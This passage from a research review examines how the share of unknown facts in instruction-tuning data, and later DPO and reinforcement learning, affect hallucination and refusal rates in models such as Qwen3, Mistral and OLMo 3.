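Those notes are part of UNIT (uncertainty-aware instruction tuning), which Wu and colleagues propose as an alternative to filtering. UNIT leaves the human answer intact and appends a section listing the claims that the base model was uncertain about. If there are more than ten, UNIT replaces the list with a warning that most of the answer may be unreliable. If there are none, it appends a statement of confidence.

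Across the experiments, UNIT did not significantly change the truthfulness or helpfulness of the answers themselves. With all of LFRQA, truthfulness on biographies was 49.82% with UNIT and 50.15% without it. The model still had to learn to produce every uncertain claim, so labelling those claims afterwards apparently did not undo the harm. Gekhman and colleagues instead replaced the unknown answers, which avoided the harm from long training.

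The notes were also a poor guide to which claims were false. The researchers averaged the share of false claims a model flagged and the share of true claims it did not flag, so random flagging would score 50%. UNIT scored between 50% and 55%. Even with the best possible cut-off, flagging claims by their CCP would have reached only about 62%. The filter therefore removed claims that were unlikely according to the base model, but these were only loosely related to the claims a tuned model gets wrong.

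### True facts and facts the model believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) varies both the source of the answers, as *FLAME* did, and the claims they contain, as Wu and colleagues did. The researchers tuned three chat models (Mistral-7B, Gemma 7B and Llama-2 7B) to write biographies, plot summaries or explanations of medical terms. The models were already instruction-tuned, and the researchers used LoRA and added no general instructions, so the experiment concerns the content of factual answers and not the size of a mixture.

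The training text came either from Wikipedia or from the model itself, which wrote ten documents about each subject. The researchers split the text into claims and filtered them in one of two ways:

- **By truth:** they kept a claim if the Wikipedia text supported it. All the Wikipedia claims passed automatically.
- **By belief:** they kept a claim if a simple classifier, reading the model's internal activations, predicted that it was true. They had trained this classifier on claims about other subjects.

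Another language model then joined the surviving claims into a document. The researchers gave every version of a document the same number of claims so that length would not determine the result. They also made a version of the model's own text with randomly chosen claims. The table shows the percentage of supported claims, averaged over three runs for the tuned models.

| Training text | Mistral, biographies | Gemma, biographies | Llama-2, biographies | Llama-2, plots |
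|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 | 25.8 |
| Wikipedia, filtered by belief | 66.9 | 42.6 | – | 37.3 |
| Model's own, random claims | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Model's own, filtered by truth | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| Model's own, filtered by belief | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 | 59.2 |

The second and third rows support Wu and colleagues' main finding without two of its confounds, since both versions have the same number of claims and the same model joined the claims together. Filtering Wikipedia text by belief helped in all eight available comparisons, by 6 to 30 points. The ninth comparison is missing because the classifier rejected every Wikipedia claim about people for Llama-2. Llama-2 surely knew some of those facts, so the classifier may not reliably measure what a model knows.

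Training on true claims that the model had written itself worked better than training on true claims from Wikipedia in all nine combinations of model and subject, by 4 to 33 points. This agrees with *FLAME*, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers say they trained for ten times as many steps on the Wikipedia text because they had only one document per subject instead of ten. A model that trains longer on unfamiliar facts has more chance to fit them, and Gekhman and colleagues saw most of the harm when models fit such facts.

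The random version, which has no filter for truth or belief, is less favourable to *FLAME*'s approach. The model's own text beat Wikipedia in only six of the nine combinations. On medical terms, Mistral scored 41.1% after training on its own random claims and 56.8% after training on Wikipedia. A model's own text can therefore be worse training data than human text if it contains enough errors.

Surprisingly, filtering claims by whether the model believed them generally worked better than filtering them by whether they were true, even though it left false claims in the training data. Wikipedia supported 85.6% of the claims that remained in Mistral's biographies, but only 63.5% of those that remained in Gemma's plot summaries. For these models, whether a claim matched the model's existing beliefs seems to have mattered more than whether it was true, much as Goldberg's argument would predict.

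However, part of the advantage comes from vagueness. Claims that passed only the belief filter were shorter. For example, "He was taught the classics", about George Washington, passed only the belief filter, while a claim about where he lived after 1752 passed only the truth filter. Two answers with the same number of claims can therefore differ in how informative they are. After belief filtering, one of Mistral's biographies said only that the physicist Gregor Wentzel "was born and is known for his work". Two readers rated 100 of Mistral's biographies for detail from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.95.

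The higher percentages came with fewer supported claims in total. Before this training, Mistral made about 63 claims per biography, roughly 19 of them supported. After training on its own belief-filtered text, it made between 10 and 11, about 8 of them supported, and declined 29% of requests.

Belief filtering had no such advantage on TriviaQA, where the model gives one short answer. Mistral scored 72.9% after training on its own truth-filtered answers and 71.0% after training on belief-filtered ones, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Training on the dataset's correct answers reduced its score from 68.3% to 44.2%. This drop is consistent with the earlier experiments on short questions, but the researchers didn't separate the answers Mistral knew from those it didn't, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of unknown facts.

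The effects of the filtered text also spread between subjects. Mistral trained on its own belief-filtered plot summaries scored 68.6% on biographies, up from 29.6%, but it declined 44.5% of the requests. After training on biographies, it scored 53.6% on medical terms, up from 34.6%, and almost never declined. It made 24 claims per medical answer instead of 66, so it had at least learned to write less about a subject that its new training data didn't cover. This spread differs from Dang and colleagues' finding that harm stays mostly within similarly worded questions. General habits, such as how much to write, may carry over to new subjects more easily than damage to particular facts does.

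## Changing the known share in open-ended conversations, and comparing larger mixtures

Becker and colleagues tried to separate the effect of unknown facts from the changes in length and style that come with filtering. They compared several filters on the same conversations, then ran a test that mainly changed how many of the claims in the answers were known. They also compared their small dataset with two large public mixtures.

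The small dataset was the 3,468 Open Assistant exchanges mentioned earlier. The base models were Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes the training data. Every model was trained on these exchanges for five epochs with the same settings.

### Five questions for every claim

In Becker and colleagues' main method, Recall Rewrite, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini splits each human-written answer into claims and writes five questions about every claim that depends on stored knowledge. The base model answers each question twice, and GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with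 a refusal if it judges that too little is left.

One human-written answer included the correct figure for dark matter's share of the matter in the universe, about 85%. Qwen's output was 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Recall Rewrite removed the 85% figure and kept the rest of the answer.

The test also misclassifies some claims. One claim was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Qwen gave the right year in nine of ten answers, but the questions also asked for the city, and three answers named the wrong one, so the claim counted as unknown. Of the 8,199 claims counted as unknown, 392 were supported by at least six of the ten answers, and another 1,575 were not contradicted by any answer. If Qwen knew all of these, the unknown share of the knowledge-dependent claims would be about 16% instead of 21%.

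GPT-5 mini was also too quick to refuse. It turned 302 answers into refusals, and 114 of these had lost at most a quarter of their knowledge-dependent claims. It refused a logic puzzle about whether someone who had eaten no food could have eaten pizza, although it had removed no claims from the answer.

### Fewer false claims and many more refusals

The table compares Recall Rewrite with ordinary tuning, FLAME, Wu and colleagues' filter, and Evidence Rewrite, which starts from the base model's answers and keeps only the claims Wikipedia supports. All the models started from Qwen3-4B-Base. They answered 500 requests from WildHalu, the entity benchmark Wu and colleagues used, and wrote 500 biographies.

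| Training answers | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: number of supported claims | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 2 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 | 33.4 |
| Wu and colleagues' filter | 81.2% | 0 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 1 | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 | 39.9 |
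| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 55 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 | 76.4 |

The percentages of supported claims exclude refusals, but FActScore in this study counts each refusal as a fully supported answer, so a model that refused every request would score 100.

Recall Rewrite raised the biography FActScore by 42 points, mostly through refusals. A fairer comparison uses only the 248 people whom both the ordinary model and the Recall Rewrite model described. About 49% of the ordinary model's claims about them were true, compared with about 56% of the Recall Rewrite model's, an improvement of roughly 8 points.

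Most of the refusals were sensible. The ordinary model had described 248 of the people the Recall Rewrite model declined to describe, and for 224 of them, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. For example, the ordinary model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won *The Voice*. Across all 500 biographies, Recall Rewrite cut the number of false claims from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but it halved the number of true ones.

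Other refusals were plainly unhelpful. The Recall Rewrite model refused to describe Lovenox, a blood-clot drug, though the ordinary model had made 21 claims about it, all true. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. Its training data contained refusals of similar requests, such as "Tell me a funny joke!", so the model had probably learned to refuse them.

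Wu and colleagues' filter provides better evidence that removing uncertain claims makes answers more accurate. The model trained on the filtered answers made about 2,900 fewer false claims in its biographies than the ordinary model, while making almost as many true claims and refusing just as rarely. The rewritten style could again account for some of this reduction.

FLAME did not help, although Lin and colleagues found a gain of about 5 points on biographies with Llama-2 70B. Qwen3-4B is much smaller, and its own answers probably contain more errors for it to learn. Evidence Rewrite's better results are consistent with this, since it also starts from Qwen's answers but removes the unsupported claims.

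None of the methods reduced general ability much. The average score on four tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions was 69.8 after ordinary tuning, 69.4 with FLAME, 68.5 with Wu and colleagues' filter and 68.9 with Recall Rewrite.

Recall Rewrite had a similar effect on OLMo 3 7B. The share of supported claims rose from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies and from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu, while the number of biography requests the model refused rose from 3 to 120.

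### All, half or none of the claims known

For the controlled test, Becker and colleagues built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Among claims that depended on stored knowledge, they kept only known ones in the first set, equal numbers of known and unknown ones in the second, and only unknown ones in the third. They kept claims that did not depend on stored knowledge in all three sets, so unknown claims made up less than half of all claims in the second set and less than 100% in the third.

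| Known share of knowledge-dependent claims | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: number of supported claims | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

This is the most direct evidence so far that unknown facts cause harm in open-ended conversation, because the prompts, refusals and training settings were the same each time. Answer length did vary, but it's unlikely to explain the result, because the fully known answers had the most claims (16.5 on average, against 13.8 and 12.6), and longer training answers led to more hallucination in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments.

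The clearest effect was on refusals. After training on the same 302 refusal examples, one model declined 214 biographies and another declined only 13. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that refusals need to be matched to unknown questions. The half-unknown set trained the model to refuse some requests beyond its knowledge but answer others, so the refusals no longer clearly separated what it knew from what it didn't.

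It is less certain how much unknown facts reduced the accuracy of the answers themselves. A model that declines to write about obscure people will have a higher share of true claims in its remaining biographies, even if it has become no better at writing them. In the main comparison, leaving out the people the Recall Rewrite model declined to write about would have raised the ordinary model's score from 36% to about 49%, a rise as large as the 12-point gap between the fully known and half-unknown sets. The gap on WildHalu is better evidence of a change in accuracy because the models differ less in how often they refuse, but it is only 6 points.

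Refusals can still benefit users. The model trained on known claims made about 2,500 false claims in its biographies, while the model trained on the half-unknown set made about 6,500.

### The missing range between none and half

The controlled test has no point between 0% and 50% unknown, which is where the unknown share of most instruction mixtures probably lies. The results are compatible with harm that grows steadily over that range or appears almost immediately. A set with 5% unknown claims would lower the share of supported claims in biographies by about 1.2 points if the harm grew linearly, but by about 12 points if 5% did as much harm as 50%.

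The harm did not grow further as the unknown share rose from 50% to 100%. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with short questions, accuracy seemed to fall slowly at first and faster later, so this pattern may not hold for long answers.

Another experiment from the same study provides some intermediate evidence. It used stricter and more lenient versions of Recall Rewrite's test, this time with 100 refusals in every training set. With the more lenient versions, roughly 5 or 6% of the remaining knowledge-dependent claims were ones the standard test would have rejected.

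| Rule for keeping a claim | Knowledge-dependent claims kept | WildHalu: claims supported | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.4% | 82.8% | 43.9% | 66 | 49.7 |
| Only one supporting question needed | 83.2% | 80.9% | 43.0% | 34 | 45.3 |
| Contradictions ignored | 84.7% | 80.5% | 43.2% | 38 | 42.9 |
| No contradictions allowed | 62.3% | 84.3% | 49.3% | 40 | 49.3 |
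| Three questions with both answers supporting | 53.6% | 82.3% | 49.8% | 65 | 53.2 |

With the lenient rules, biography FActScore fell by 4 to 7 points, but the share of supported claims fell by less than one point, so much of the FActScore drop came from fewer refusals. On WildHalu, the share of supported claims fell by about 2 points, a third of the drop in the controlled test. That would be a large drop for such a small share of unknown facts.

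These differences are too small to rely on. The number of refused biographies also fell, from 66 to 40, when the researchers tightened the rule to allow no contradictions. Purer training data should not have made the model less likely to refuse, so a change of that size may be chance. The extra claims were also borderline, such as facts that the model recalled in response to only one question. A set in which 5% of the claims were entirely unfamiliar might do more harm.

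The stricter rules, however, improved accuracy on biographies by 5 or 6 points. If the strictest rule is the right test of knowledge, about a third of the claims kept by the standard rule are unknown, and training on them does noticeable harm. But the strictest rule also shortened the training answers from 16.5 claims to 13.9, which could have made the model more cautious whether or not the removed claims were unknown.

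About 21% of the knowledge-dependent claims in the original Open Assistant answers were unknown. When the model trained on these answers wrote biographies, only 36.0% of its claims were supported, compared with 39.5% for the model trained on the half-unknown set. This seems to be evidence that most of the harm occurs by the time a fifth of the claims are unknown.

That comparison is unreliable because the half-unknown set included 302 added refusals that the original set lacked. With the standard Recall Rewrite rule, the model refused 252 biographies after training on 302 refusals but only 66 after training on 100, and the share of supported claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. That drop is about as large as the one between the fully known and half-unknown sets. The original set also had more answers, and they were written by people rather than rewritten by GPT-5 mini. Any of these differences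 could hide an effect of the unknown share or be mistaken for one.

Training models on sets with 5%, 10% and 20% unknown claims, all with the same refusals, would show how hallucination changes with the share of unknown claims. Researchers would need to repeat each training run and would probably need more than 500 biographies, since small effects were hard to detect even in short question answering.

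### A mixture 270 times as large

Becker and colleagues also tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the supervised part of Tülu 3, a public mixture from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), it has 939,344 prompts, about 270 times as many as the Open Assistant set. Just over half are mathematics or coding problems. Another 100,000 come from real users' conversations with GPT-4, and 7,132, less than 1% of the total, come from Open Assistant. If unrelated tasks can dilute unknown facts, they should do so in this mixture.

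| Training data | WildHalu: FActScore | WildHalu: claims supported | Biographies: FActScore | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant, 3,468 examples | 74.4 | 76.6% | 34.1 | 36.0% | 5,061 |
| Tülu 3, 939,344 examples | 77.2 | 79.1% | 33.3 | 34.4% | 2,689 |

Refusals hardly affect these scores, since neither model refused more than four requests on either benchmark. The model trained on the larger mixture was slightly more accurate on WildHalu and slightly less accurate on biographies. The Tülu 3 model's claims in biographies were no more likely to be true, and it made about 3,900 fewer false ones only because it wrote less.

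The Tülu 3 mixture includes 10,983 examples of requests that a model should decline, yet the tuned model declined only one of the 500 requests for biographies. Training on examples of declining other kinds of request evidently didn't make it decline when it had no information about a person.

Becker and colleagues fairly conclude that more data alone does not remove the problem. But they did not measure how many of Tülu 3's claims Qwen didn't know, so their results don't show that unknown facts do as much harm in a large mixture as in a small one. The unknown share could be far below 21%, and something else, such as the base model's existing tendency to guess, may then be responsible for most of the false claims.

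The missing comparison is between models tuned on Tülu 3 with and without its unknown claims. Checking the whole mixture would be expensive, but a random sample would be enough to estimate its unknown share. Processing the 3,468 Open Assistant examples cost about $44 in GPT-5 mini fees, so a Tülu 3 sample of similar size should cost roughly as much if the answers are of similar length.

The choice of facts seems to affect factual accuracy more than the size of the mixture does. The model trained on 3,468 answers with Wu and colleagues' filter beat the Tülu 3 model by 2 points on WildHalu and 11 on biographies, again with almost no refusals. But the Tülu 3 model was the better general assistant, following 72% of the prompts in the instruction-following test, compared with 57% for the model trained on the filtered answers.

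*Olmo 3* (2025) lists 2,152,112 prompts for the supervised stage of its own Instruct model, a still larger mixture that again includes a large amount of mathematics, code and logic puzzles. After this stage, 77.9% of the 7-billion-parameter model's claims on WildHalu were supported, the same share as when Becker and colleagues tuned the OLMo base model on Open Assistant. On biographies, the share was lower with the larger mixture (30.7%) than with Open Assistant (37.3%).

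This comparison is less clean than the one with Qwen. The Allen Institute started the supervised stage from a version it had already tuned to write out long reasoning, not from the base model. The official model therefore went through two rounds of supervised tuning, and either could have affected its recall. Nobody has measured the unknown share of this mixture either.

### What later training changes

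Most public assistants go through more training after instruction tuning. OLMo 3 Instruct was next trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to teach the model to favour the better one, and then with reinforcement learning on general chat, mathematics and code. Becker and colleagues tested the public 7-billion-parameter model after each stage. The last column adds the Allen Institute's own results on PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

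| Stage | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: number of supported claims | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: FActScore | PopQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 77.9% | 7 | 30.7% | 4,638 | 9 | 34.7 | 16.5% |
| After DPO | 76.6% | 25 | 45.7% | 5,230 | 200 | 66.3 | 20.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 29 | 51.8% | 4,860 | 229 | 72.4 | 14.1% |

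FActScore on biographies more than doubled, mostly because the model learned to decline requests about people it had little information on. On WildHalu, where it still answered nearly every request, accuracy hardly changed. PopQA accuracy rose and then fell below its starting point, so the later stages did not steadily improve recall. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, though, because false claims in the biographies fell from about 10,500 after supervised tuning to about 4,500 at the end, while true claims rose slightly. Recall Rewrite also reduced false claims, but it lost many more true ones.

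The preference data may explain the refusals. In many of the pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The larger model may have been better at identifying questions it lacked the facts to answer. Another Qwen model, Alibaba's finished Qwen3 4B, declined to write 243 of the 500 biographies in Becker and colleagues' test. OLMo could have learned to decline from the larger model's answers, although neither study tested this.

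Preference training can also make hallucination worse. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B and from 7.2% to 9.2% in Gemma-2-9B. A version of DPO that took factual accuracy into account lowered the rate in all seven models tested. In LLaMA-3-8B, for example, the rate fell from 29.0% to 15.4%. Which answers a developer rewards seems to matter more than whether they use preference training.

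Later training stages can also make the remaining errors harder to spot. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked successive versions of the Tülu 3 model built on Llama 3.1 8B 22,267 short questions. They counted the wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 95% per token. The base model produced 63, rising to 258 after supervised tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning. Confident correct answers also became more common, but less quickly, so the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from about 4% to 13%.

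These figures call for caution because the paper's tables give conflicting accuracy results. Mistral-7B answers fewer questions correctly after post-training in one table, but more in another. The counts also measure confidence, not the total number of errors. The Allen Institute found that the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's accuracy on PopQA barely changed across the three stages of tuning (29.3%, 29.3% and 29.1%).

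Reinforcement learning can teach a model new false claims if its questions require factual knowledge. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six models, including Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B, with rewards that depended only on the final answer. The models often made false statements in their reasoning before reaching a correct answer, and the reward reinforced those statements too. In later multiple-choice tests, the models chose the reinforced falsehoods an average of 4.8 percentage points more often. The increase was only 0.2 points for falsehoods from questions outside the training set. The effect was almost the same whether or not a model had retracted the false statement later in its reasoning.

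The effect could be smaller in open-ended answers, such as biographies, where a model has to produce the falsehood itself rather than choose it from a list. OLMo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning also concentrated on chat, mathematics and code, which may have limited the problem in that model. But a developer who removed every unknown fact from the instruction mixture could still introduce false ones during reinforcement learning. The models in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiment also became less likely to abstain when asked about the falsehoods they had been rewarded for.
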